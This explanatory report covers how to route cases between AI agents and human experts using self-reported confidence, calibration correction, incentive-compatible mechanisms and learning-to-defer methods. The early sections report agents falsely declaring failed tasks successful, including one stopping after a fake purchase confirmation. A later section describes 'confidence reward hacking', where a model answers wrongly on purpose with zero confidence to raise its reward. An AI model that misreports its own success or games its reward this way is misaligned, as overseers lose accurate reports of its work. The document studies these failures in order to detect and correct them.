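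An agent also reports on its own success when it declares a task finished. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, OpenAI's Astra claimed success on 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Two systems using Anthropic's Opus models did so on 13 of 38 and 11 of 41. When Astra claimed success, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 73% for each of the Opus systems. Such claims can be much less reliable when something unexpected happens. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tests agents on websites that researchers altered to cause trouble. Four of six agents that read the pages as text declared nearly every task finished, and 54% to 85% of those attempts had failed. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro received a fake confirmation that it had returned a purchase and stopped without checking the order.

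Calibration may have improved faster on short questions than on long tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an average calibration gap of 7 points for Claude Opus 4.6, down from 14 for Opus 4.5 and 17 for Sonnet 4. The one person who took the same test had a gap of 5 points. These results are encouraging for an office that wants quick answers from a model, but it would be risky to assume that the same model can judge an hour of its own work.

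### Why agents overestimate themselves

Training may reward confident answers. If the people or programs that score a model's answers rate firm ones above hesitant ones, the model learns to sound sure. A score that counts only right and wrong answers also gives the model no reason to state accurate probabilities. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments above tests it. A more direct test would compare otherwise identical models trained with different rewards, including a reward for accurate probabilities (calibration training).

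Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the estimating agent less critical. On one task involving a browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because it was unsure of a technical name. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Discussion between agents can also raise confidence in wrong answers. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by about 10 points when a group reached a wrong answer and by about 6 when it reached a right one.

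Estimates are far too high even before any solution exists, so anchoring on a solution can't be the main cause of overconfidence. Gemini's estimates fell from 99% to 77% once it saw the patch. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both overconfident, but only GPT favored its own patches. It rated them 23 points higher than Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. A preference for a model's own work therefore doesn't explain the overconfidence either.

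Lack of feedback is a better supported explanation. A model's training data may include a lot about how hard software tasks are for people, but little about how often the model itself fails at them. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal work. Its success rate on TBLite is 13 points higher, but its average estimate of its own success is only 3 points lower, so the gap between the two shrank mostly because the model got better at the tasks. Estimates of time show a similar problem. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked two agents how long they would need to recreate various programs. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Both tended to guess about an hour and a half, whatever the task.

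The contract experiment shows that feedback helps some models, but not all. Some remaining overconfidence is reasonable after only eight results. A model that starts at 80%, gives that belief the weight of eight earlier tasks, and then sees four successes and four failures should lower its estimate to 65%. But GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed after it was given its results.

Lack of feedback explains why estimates vary too little between models and tasks, but not why they are usually too high. Part of the reason may be that researchers tend to pick test tasks that current models often fail. An agent that estimates a 75% chance of success on every task will look overconfident on those and underconfident on easy ones. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that large models are overconfident mainly on difficult tasks, while small ones are overconfident on most kinds. Test choice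 can't fully explain the overconfidence, since GLM-5.2 was overconfident even on a set where it succeeded 73% of the time. Rewards for sounding confident could explain the rest.

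## Correcting self-reports and rewarding accurate ones

Overconfidence does little harm to routing if it is consistent and the office keeps records. If someone who says they are 90% sure has been right 60% of the time, the office can treat their next 90% as 60%.

### Recalibration

This correction, called recalibration, takes four steps:

1. Collect past cases in which someone stated a confidence and the office later learned whether the decision was right.
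2. Set some of these cases aside, and use the rest to fit a map, a rule that converts stated confidence into a corrected probability.
3. Apply the map to the cases set aside, and check that the corrected probabilities match the success rates there.
4. Correct each new report before comparing it with anyone else's.

The two usual kinds of map are Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, fits a logistic curve:

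Corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x + b)), where x = ln(s / (1 − s))

Here, s is the stated confidence, and a and b are the values that make the past results most likely. If a is 1 and b is 0, the stated confidence stays the same. If a is 0.5 and b is −0.7, a stated 99% becomes 83%, 90% becomes 60%, and 70% becomes 43%. The formula doesn't work for a stated 100%, so the office has to treat it as about 99%.

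Isotonic regression assumes only that higher confidence never goes with a lower success rate. Suppose a reviewer said 70%, 80% and 90% on 20 claims each and got 10, 9 and 14 right. The success rates are 50%, 45% and 70%, so the first two are in the wrong order. The method pools them, correcting both 70% and 80% to 19/40, or 47.5%, and 90% to 70%. It can fit curves that Platt scaling can't, but it needs more data because it estimates more numbers than Platt scaling's two.

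In the claims office, correction lowers the model's reported success rate on unusual claims from 90% to 60%, which is below reviewer A's 85%. The router therefore sends those claims to A again, and the office regains 50 correct decisions a week. A hundred past claims would be plenty for this correction, because the standard error of a 60% success rate would be about 5 points and A is 25 points ahead.

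The office needs a separate map from stated confidence to actual accuracy for each candidate. Suppose reviewer B states 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, while A states 85% and is right 85% of the time. If the office used a single map that subtracted 10 points from everyone's confidence, it would still rank B above A. The office also needs a separate map for each kind of case. If the model's stated confidence were 90% on both routine and unusual claims, a single map would change every 90% to 88%, the model's overall success rate, and the office would keep assigning it the unusual claims.

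A more elaborate correction can also fail on unfamiliar cases. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a second language model to estimate the chance that the first model's answer to a question was right. On the kind of question used for training, these estimates differed from the actual success rates by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 37 for the first model's own stated confidence. On six other sets of questions, the average gap was 24 points. Even on familiar cases, a correction goes out of date when the expert or the mix of cases changes.

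After recalibration, the office still can't tell which unusual claims the model will get wrong, because every one has the same corrected report of 60%. Recalibration has a similar limit when the reports vary. Platt scaling normally keeps them in the same order, which leaves the AUROC unchanged, and isotonic regression only merges neighboring values. Better discrimination requires new information about the case or a better report.

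### Training people to judge their own accuracy

*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared two kinds of training on 84 students who knew little about art history. The students judged the probability that artworks shown on slides came from the later of two periods. Between two rounds of 100 slides, one group received a few minutes of personal feedback, with a graph comparing each student's stated probabilities with the actual outcomes. Another group heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a third had no training. The results for the harder slides were as follows.

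| | Personal feedback | Lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Overconfidence | 19 → 11 points | 18 → 18 points | 19 → 17 points |
| Discrimination index (higher is better) | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |

Feedback reduced students' overconfidence but did not help them tell the periods apart. The lecture did help them tell the periods apart, but it did not reduce their overconfidence. On the easier slides, the lecture raised overconfidence from 4 points to 11, while feedback turned 4 points of overconfidence into 2 points of underconfidence. So an office that wants reviewers to recognize difficult claims should probably teach them about claims.

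That slight overshoot on the easier slides fits a later finding about professionals. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. In one exercise from the course, people choose between two imaginary bets. One pays $1,000 if their answer is right, and the other is a wheel spin that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Anyone who prefers the wheel should lower their stated confidence, and anyone who prefers to bet on their answer should raise it.

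After the course, the analysts were better calibrated on one task and worse on the other, although their average overconfidence across the two fell from 21 points to 1. When they gave 90% ranges for the populations of cities, their ranges had been too narrow before the course and were much better afterwards. When they judged true-or-false statements about the same subject, they had been underconfident and became more so. People who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made analysts less confident, without making them better at judging when to be confident. The study had no untrained comparison group, but a general effect of taking the test twice would not easily explain why calibration improved on one task and worsened on the other.

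Short training can still be worth the time where people are known to be overconfident. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, tested a training app on 153 business students, who each made 52 forecasts about American football games over 11 weeks. The researchers reported that less than half an hour of the more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy.

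Training that only lowers people's confidence adds little if a router already corrects their reports, but it matters more when people decide for themselves whether to pass a case on. Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict whether prospective jurors favored physician-assisted suicide, and let them consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. People seldom looked at it, were highly overconfident, and did worse than the equation. Ordinary feedback on results and calibration did not reduce their overconfidence in two experiments, but more intensive calibration feedback did in a third. People then relied on the equation more and made better judgments.

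### Training AI models with a reward for calibration

Developers often train language models to reason by rewarding only right answers, which gives the models no reason to state accurate confidence. Damani and colleagues added a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

Reward = o − (q − o)²

Here o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward peaks at p², when q equals p. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right.

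The size of the penalty matters because a model can also get perfect calibration by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. That earns 0, which is never better than the p² an honest attempt earns on average. If the penalty were doubled, an honest attempt would earn 2p² − p on average. For a question the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly, this is −0.12, so a deliberate error would score higher. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and found that it can occur on practical datasets. They also derived a family of rewards that rule it out, including some that push a model towards underconfidence. An office that loses more from overconfidence than from underconfidence might prefer a model trained with one of these.

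Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. The questions required the model to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. After ordinary training, the model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, with an average calibration gap of 37 points and an AUROC of 0.50. With the new reward, the figures were 62.1%, 3 points and 0.69. On six other sets of questions, the new reward gave a gap of 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training, and an AUROC of 0.68. The improvement in calibration therefore only partly transferred to unfamiliar questions, but the model could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Recalibration can remove the remaining gap once the office has some results, so it is useful to combine the two methods.

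Other researchers have built on the same idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the Brier score, and it draws on the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training that works like a betting game, in which a confident model wins a lot if it is right and loses a lot if it is wrong.

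### Agents trained on the outcomes of their own attempts

An agent working through a long task needs to predict how the whole attempt will end, which is harder than judging one answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, from October 2026, describes a way to train agents to do this. A Qwen2.5-7B agent attempts each task in a simulated household six times, and at every step it states the probability that the attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, the agent receives a reward of 1 − (c − Y)² for each statement, where c is the stated probability and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The experiment compares four versions of this reward with a control that rewards the agent only for stating its confidence in the right format.

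The average calibration gap fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, but much of this came from the agent learning that success is rare. Only about 20% of attempts succeeded, and because failed attempts ran longer, 6% of all steps belonged to successful ones. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its final Brier score over all steps was between 0.044 and 0.054, while a constant forecast of 6% would have scored about 0.054.

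Discrimination also improved, though less. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the control. The 10% of early steps with the highest confidence led to success 56% to 66% of the time, up from 49%. Training did not reduce the agent's success rate.

The experiment tested whether the agent's confidence reflected more than the passage of time by comparing it with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken and predicts failure more strongly as that number grows. Over whole attempts, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, higher than that of every trained agent (0.74 to 0.80). Over the first three steps, the baseline did no better than chance, so the trained agent's advantage there must come from something else, mostly the difficulty of the task. Training did not clearly help the agent distinguish good attempts from bad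 ones at the same household task.

Training benefits a router by warning it earlier. At the first step, training raised the AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, so the router could almost immediately hand over some tasks that the agent would fail. A router that can wait for three steps gains little. If it kept only the half of tasks with the highest average confidence over those steps, the agent would succeed on about 35% of them with training and 36% without it. Each version was trained only once, on a small model, so the result needs repeating on stronger agents.

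### Why people and agents might not report honestly

The Brier score can work as an incentive as well as a measure. Suppose an expert with a 60% chance of being right receives a penalty equal to the squared error. The average penalty is 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.33 for saying 90%, as with the model's unusual claims earlier. In general, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when the stated probability q equals the true probability p. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Absolute error doesn't have this property, since the average penalty would be 0.48 for saying 60% and only 0.40 for saying 100%.

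The incentive can fail when advisers gain from being chosen. Suppose several outside adjusters give the office an answer and a confidence on every claim. The office fines each of them $100 times the squared error of their confidence and pays $20 to the one whose answer it uses. An adjuster with a 60% chance of being right is fined $9 more on average for saying 90% than for saying 60%, but comes out $11 ahead if the exaggeration wins the claim. A fine of $300 times the squared error would deter this adjuster. It would not deter one who is right 84% of the time from saying 86% to beat a rival's 85%, because that exaggeration costs only 12 cents on average, but it also does the office little harm.

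Experts may also be tempted to misreport to routers that learn from experience, because a good score brings more cases or more influence. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) shows that experts have no reason to misreport to some standard algorithms that use squared error, but can have one if the algorithm uses absolute error. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) gives examples of experts who gain influence over other common algorithms by misreporting. In *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024), the router picks one expert at a time, and an expert's chance of selection falls in a straight line as the penalty rises. Experts therefore have the best chance of selection when their expected penalty is lowest, and under a proper scoring rule they achieve this by reporting honestly. This removes the incentive to misreport for experts who consider only the next selection,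 but not necessarily for those who plan further ahead.

People may also understate their competence to avoid hard work or blame. If A is tired of unusual claims and reports 55% accuracy on them, the router leaves them with the model, at 60%, and the office gets 50 fewer right each week. Kelly and Mandel note that intelligence analysts may have reason to understate their confidence to avoid blame, and cite earlier research in which analysts were most underconfident where accountability was likely to be greatest.

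Recalibration can correct the reports of someone who habitually overstates or understates their confidence. It works less well if they know their reports are being adjusted, because someone whose 90% is treated as 60% can start saying 99%.

### Auctions, reputation and spot checks

A simple bonus for success isn't enough to elicit accurate self-reports. In *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013) consider a buyer who gives a task to whoever claims to be most reliable and pays a fixed sum if the task succeeds. If attempting the task costs nothing, everyone will claim a 100% chance of success, since failing pays no less than not being chosen.

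Porter and colleagues propose an auction in which the winner can lose money if it fails. Each agent reports its cost and its chance of success. The buyer chooses the agent with the highest expected value, which is the chance of success times the value of the task, minus the cost.

| | Cost | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | $30 | 50% | $75 |
| Agent 2 | $100 | 100% | $110 |
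| Agent 3 | $60 | 90% | $129 |

Agent 3 wins and is paid the value it actually produces minus the $110 the buyer could have expected from the next best agent. It therefore receives $100 for a success and pays $110 for a failure, and it expects to earn $19 after its own costs. If agent 1 claimed a 100% chance of success, it would win with an apparent value of $180. It would then receive $81 for a success or pay $129 for a failure, and would lose $54 on average. Each agent's best strategy is to tell the truth, whatever the others report.

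This remedy assumes that everyone agrees on whether the task succeeded, and that the winner can pay after a failure. An employer usually can't fine a reviewer $110 for a bad decision, though it could write such a term into a contract with an AI company. The auction also assumes that agents know their own chances of success. If agent 1 believed it would always succeed, it would still win the task and lose money. Penalties may eventually drive such agents out, but they don't prevent the first bad decisions. Incentives make agents report what they believe, so the office still has to compare those reports with actual results to correct honest overconfidence.

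In *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014) object to Porter's auction on similar grounds and add reputation, combining an agent's self-report with the experience of others who have used it. A buyer who has given an agent ten tasks can then benefit from the experience of another who has given it fifty. Payments still depend on success, and the researchers prove that honest reporting is then the best policy under their assumptions. They assume, for example, that reporters gain nothing directly when a task goes to someone else, which would not hold for a reviewer who recommends a friend. Computing the best allocation is slow when there are many combinations, although their program could handle 50 agents and 6 tasks within a minute.

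Spot checks are easier to introduce in an ordinary office. The office can send reviewers some claims regardless of how confident they say they are, then compare their decisions with known answers. Suppose A reports 55% confidence on unusual claims but gets 17 of 20 checked claims right. Someone who was right 55% of the time would get at least 17 right in only about one of every 200 such checks. Spot checks depend on reviewers not recognizing them and not making mistakes on purpose. They work better against overstated confidence than understated confidence, because right answers are harder to fake than wrong ones.

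### Capability descriptions of AI agents

When AI agents delegate work to other agents, the self-report is often a published description. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an open standard for communication between agents, each agent can have an agent card, a file that lists its skills and explains how to send it work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that collects cards from a directory, finds the skill description closest in meaning to the task, and sends the task to the matching agent. In the guide's example, a data analysis agent offers to "run hypothesis tests" and "fit regression models". Such a description may help the coordinator find agents that do the right kind of work, but it doesn't give the probability of success that a router needs.

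The agent's owner writes the card and may earn money whenever a router chooses the agent, so the owner has an incentive to exaggerate. *Beyond DNS* (2025) points out that the attributes on A2A cards are self-declared, and proposes a format that can include attributes audited by a third party. An owner can digitally sign an A2A card, but *We Have All the Cards* (2026) explains that signatures can establish only where a card came from and whether anyone has altered it, so a signed card can still contain exaggerated claims. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes directories that remove expired, revoked or untrusted agents from search results. This helps protect against impostors, but a genuine agent with an inflated description could still appear.

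*TessIndex* (2026) goes further by testing agents before listing them as verified. An agent attempts an example task in a protected computing environment, and the system checks the evidence the agent produces against fixed rules. Passing shows that the agent can do this kind of task in a way that others can check, but is weak evidence of how often the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 50% chance of passing one test and about a 0.1% chance of passing ten in a row.

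Montreuil (2026) warns in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* that outsiders may also try to manipulate a router into sending cases to weaker agents, raising costs or overloading human experts. A router that relies only on cards would have difficulty detecting changes in its agents' performance. The claims office can reasonably use cards to draw up a shortlist, then test each agent on about a hundred of the office's recent claims before assigning it live ones.

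## Deciding who gets each case

Once the office has a corrected estimate of each candidate's chance of being right, it needs a rule for assigning cases. The rule has to weigh accuracy along with the cost of reviewers' time, the severity of different errors, and the number of claims the best reviewer can handle, so it won't always choose the most accurate candidate.

### The optimal deferral rule

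Suppose an AI model can either decide a case itself or defer it to one human. A wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, and c is the cost of asking the human, measured in wrong decisions. If x is everything the system can see about the case, the expected losses are:

Model decides: 1 − P(model right | x)

Human decides: 1 − P(human right | x) + c

Deferring has the lower expected loss when:

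P(human right | x) − P(model right | x) > c

The total loss is the sum of the losses on individual cases, so a router that makes the better choice on every case has the lowest total loss of any rule that uses the same information.

On unusual claims, reviewer A is right 85% of the time and the model 60%, a difference of 25 points. If a wrong decision costs the office $1,000, the model should defer these claims to A as long as A's time costs less than $250 per claim. On routine claims, the model is right 95% of the time and A 90%, so the model should keep them even if A's time costs nothing.

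The same reasoning works for several experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) gives a short proof that, if asking is free, the router should find the expert most likely to be right and defer to that expert only if the model is less likely to be right. To allow for different fees and error costs, *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests defining the cost of deferring to expert j as:

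Costⱼ = αⱼ × (1 if expert j is wrong, 0 if right) + βⱼ

Here αⱼ is the cost of an error and βⱼ is a fixed fee for asking. Suppose an error costs $1,000, A's time costs $200 per claim, B's costs $30, and the model costs almost nothing. On an unusual claim, the expected cost is $150 + $200 = $350 for A, $300 + $30 = $330 for B, and $400 for the model. B should get the claim, although A is much more likely to be right.

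### Errors with different costs

Paying a fraudulent claim may cost far more than rejecting a valid one, since the claimant can appeal a rejection. Suppose 20 of the 200 unusual claims are fraudulent, paying a fraudulent claim costs $10,000, and rejecting a valid one costs $1,000. If A and B each decided all 200 claims, they could have the following results.

| | Fraudulent claims paid | Valid claims rejected | Claims right | Cost of errors |
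|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 12 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 85% | $138,000 |
| Reviewer B | 2 of 20 | 58 of 180 | 70% | $78,000 |

B makes twice as many errors, but they cost far less. The router should therefore choose the candidate with the lowest expected cost, which means estimating two error rates for each person instead of one. With these costs, the model should also reject any claim with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being fraudulent, even though most of the claims it rejects near that threshold will be valid.

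### Limited capacity

If A can take only 100 unusual claims a week and B takes the rest, the office gets 760 + 85 + 70 = 915 claims right instead of 930. This assumes A gets a random half of the unusual claims. The office can do better if it can tell which unusual claims are tangled and send those to A. In the earlier example, half of the unusual claims were tangled, and A beat B by 75% to 55% on those and by 95% to 85% on the simple ones.

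| A's 100 unusual claims | A gets right | B gets right | Office total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simple ones | 95 | 55 | 910 |
| A random half | 85 | 70 | 915 |
| The tangled ones | 75 | 85 | 920 |

A should take the tangled claims, even though A gets fewer of them right than of the simple ones, because A's lead over B is 20 points on tangled claims and only 10 on simple ones. Economists call this comparative advantage. When an expert's time is scarce, the router should give the expert the cases where their lead over the next available candidate is largest.

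One way to apply this is to subtract a penalty from A's expected accuracy on every claim and raise it until only 100 claims still go to A. Any penalty between 10 and 20 percentage points would leave A with only the tangled claims. Some researchers build such penalties into the router's training. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that staff work different shifts and take days off, so a penalty fixed during training may not suit the people available on a given day.

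They collect cases into batches, such as a day's work, and assign each batch as a whole. Let z be 1 if a candidate gets a case and 0 otherwise. The software looks for the assignment with the largest value of:

Σ P(candidate right on case) × z, added up over all cases and candidates

Each case must go to exactly one candidate, and no candidate can get more cases than their limit. Finding the best assignment for a large batch can take a very long time, but in the paper's tests, running the software for more than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement. The drawback of batching is that each case has to wait until its batch is ready.

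### Learning the rule from past decisions

In the claims office, a few percentages are enough to apply the rule. Real cases differ in many ways at once, so researchers use a method called learning to defer, in which they train a router on past cases for which they know the right answer and what the human decided.

An older method, rejection learning, goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow in 1970. The model defers every case where its confidence is below a threshold. This ignores how good the human is, so a model that is 60% likely to be right may defer to someone who is 55% likely to be right. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). They trained the model and the router together to minimize an objective that included the human's errors. The resulting system was more accurate than one trained by rejection learning, whatever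 share of cases it deferred.

A simpler design uses two separate predictors, one for the right answer and one for whether the human will be right, and defers to the human when the human's predicted chance of being right is higher than the model's. Joint training, by contrast, lets a model with limited capacity concentrate on the cases it will keep. If A will decide the unusual claims anyway, the model can be bad at them with little harm, as long as this makes it better at routine ones. Alves and colleagues see this as a risk, because if A is ill, the model has to decide the claims it is worst at. They train the two parts separately, which seems wiser for an office where staff availability varies.

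Joint training also needs the right objective. The number of errors is hard to minimize directly because a small change to a network's weights usually leaves all its decisions the same, so the error count doesn't show which way to adjust them. Researchers therefore minimize a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it leads to the optimal rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The one that Madras and colleagues used is not consistent, so even with unlimited data, minimizing it might not lead to the optimal rule. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proposed a consistent surrogate.

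### A training objective step by step

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. For a claim, the network computes a score for "pay", "reject" and "defer", and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

q(k) = e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all options)

The system takes the option with the largest share. During training, each past case adds the following loss:

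Loss = −ln q(right answer) − h × ln q(defer)

Here h is 1 if the human decided the case correctly and 0 if not. The first term is large when the network gives the right answer a small share. The second is large when the network gives deferral a small share on a case the human got right. Because the shares must add up to 1, the network can't give both the right answer and deferral a large share.

The average loss over many cases that look like x is:

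−Σ P(y | x) × ln q(y) − P(human right | x) × ln q(defer)

The sum runs over the possible answers y. An expression like this is smallest when the shares are proportional to the probabilities that multiply the logarithms. Those probabilities add up to 1 + P(human right | x), so each best share is the corresponding probability divided by that total. For two claims where "pay" is the likelier answer, and where the human is A, the best shares are:

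| | Pay | Reject | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claim, probabilities | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Routine claim, best shares | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Unusual claim, probabilities | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Unusual claim, best shares | 32% | 22% | 46% |

The system pays the routine claim and defers the unusual one to the human. In general, "defer" has the largest share exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. Deferring in exactly those cases is optimal when the human's advice is free.

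A router with fees or workload limits also needs the actual probability that the human is right. In theory, it can recover this as q(defer) / (1 − q(defer)), which gives 0.46 / 0.54, or about 85%, for the unusual claim. But a real network can give "defer" a share of 60%, which would imply that the human has a 150% chance of being right. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick showed in 2022 that estimates from this objective are poorly calibrated. Their one-vs-all method trains a separate yes-or-no prediction for each possible answer and another for whether the human is right, so every estimate is between 0% and 100%.

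*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extended both objectives to several experts while keeping them consistent. According to Alves and colleagues, the one-vs-all version works better with several experts too, because its estimates are better calibrated. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lists further extensions, including one for estimating quantities such as the cost of a claim. Researchers have also developed two-stage methods that train a router for an existing model, which is useful to an office that buys its model.

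### Few past decisions and new experts

The original multi-expert methods assume that every expert has decided every training case. An insurance office normally has only one reviewer's decision on each claim, and having all the others review thousands of old claims would be expensive.

Alves and colleagues need only one decision per case. They train a single predictor for the whole team, with the reviewer's identity as an input. If everyone finds forged invoices difficult, the predictor can learn this from the whole team's claims while still learning that one person is unusually good at spotting them.

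Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, try to train a router with very few expert decisions by generating artificial ones. Their system uses a small set of an expert's past answers to predict whether the expert would be right on images the expert never saw. When its confidence in a prediction is at least 95%, it adds the prediction to its training data and learns to make the same prediction for a distorted copy of the image. After this training, it generates answers for every expert and image to train the router.

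They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with ten simulated experts who each recognized 8 of 10 kinds of image perfectly and got the other two wrong. Some of the experts were not used in training the router. With 100 real labels per expert, the combined system classified about 89% of images correctly, compared with 76% for the model alone, 82% for the average expert, and 86% for a system whose router didn't distinguish between experts. The researchers used a small, weak model because a modern one would get nearly every image right, leaving few to defer to an expert.

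Deferring to weak experts reduced accuracy. When the experts knew only 2 of the 10 kinds, the two best versions of the router were 0.9 and 3.6 points less accurate than the model alone. The optimal rule can't do worse than the model because it can always let the model decide, so these routers must have overestimated the experts. An office should compare a trained router with the model alone before using it.

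In *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025) handle new experts by summarizing each expert's record with a few numbers. For each possible answer, they calculate how often the expert was right when that answer was correct, adding one right and one wrong decision to the record to pull the rate towards 50%.

Suppose a new reviewer correctly identified the cause of 9 out of 10 storm claims and 3 out of 10 subsidence claims. Adding one correct and one incorrect answer to each record puts the reviewer's estimated chance of being right at 10/12, or 83%, for storm claims and 4/12, or 33%, for subsidence claims. If the model is 60% likely to be right on both, the reviewer should get the claims that look like storm damage and the model should handle the others.

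The router learns to compare numbers like these, and their uncertainty, with the model's confidence. It doesn't learn who is good at what, so the same comparison works for someone with a specialty that nobody in the training data had. Strong and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 28% over earlier methods on medical images for experts who differed from those in training. The office can also use what it already knows about a new reviewer, such as a qualification in building surveying, to set a starting estimate.

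### Error costs and workload limits in fraud review

Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud detection company Feedzai, tested their approach on a public dataset of a million artificial bank account applications, modeled on real ones. In this dataset, 1.1% of applications were fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and a router then divided these alerts between nine simulated analysts and a second model. The router learned from about 2,900 past decisions by each analyst.

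Missing a fraud carried a penalty of 1. In the main scenarios, wrongly rejecting a legitimate customer carried a penalty of 0.057, so one missed fraud was as bad as about 18 wrongful rejections. The researchers also tried penalties for wrongful rejection that were five times lower and five times higher. Training gave more weight to cases with larger penalties. In each test, each analyst and the second model had to take about a tenth of the alerts, although a real office could give the model far more.

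The comparison included a one-vs-all router that sent each case to the analyst or model with the highest estimated chance of being right, or to the next best if that one could take no more cases. The costs per 100 alerts were as follows.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a wrongful rejection | Model alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | Alves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
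| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The new router's costs were 6% to 15% lower than those of the one-vs-all router and 1% to 19% lower than those of random assignment. In the second row, about half of the improvement over the model alone came from sharing the alerts with analysts at random, and the rest came from choosing who got each alert.

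Unlike the one-vs-all router, the new router uses one predictor for the whole team and assigns each batch as a whole. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. An office that already has a router could try batch assignment first, because it requires no retraining.

When wrongful rejections were penalized least, predictions of which decisions an analyst would get right were slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC below 0.5. In that setting, the router beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 tests when 5% of legitimate applications were flagged, but still did so in 22 of 25 when 15% were flagged. Part of that gain may have come from choosing the right alerts for the model, whose accuracy was easier to predict than the analysts'.

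### Deferral without training

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, avoid training a router altogether. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of plausible answers instead of one. The set has a guaranteed chance of containing the right answer. For a 90% guarantee, the simplest version works like this:

1. Run the model on, say, 1,000 past cases with known answers, and note the probability it gave to the right answer each time.
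2. Find the level that about 90% of those probabilities reach. Suppose it is 0.2.
3. For a new case, put every answer with a probability of at least 0.2 into the set.
4. If the set contains exactly one answer, accept it. If it contains several, defer the case to an expert.

Suppose the office must decide what caused some water damage, and the model gives storm 50%, flood 30%, burst pipe 15% and wear 5%. The set is storm and flood, so the case goes to a reviewer. The method chooses the reviewer using only past cases where the reviewer's answer and the right answer were each either storm or flood. If reviewer A was right on 70% of those cases and reviewer B on 90%, B gets the case even if A is better overall.

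The guarantee is an average over all cases, and it holds if new cases come from the same mix as past ones. Sets that contained the right answer for 97% of routine claims and 62% of unusual ones would still meet a 90% guarantee, since routine claims make up four-fifths of the total. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the model is right in 90% of the cases it decides alone, because it covers all the sets, including those with several answers. An office should therefore measure the model's accuracy on the cases the model decides alone, separately for each kind of case.

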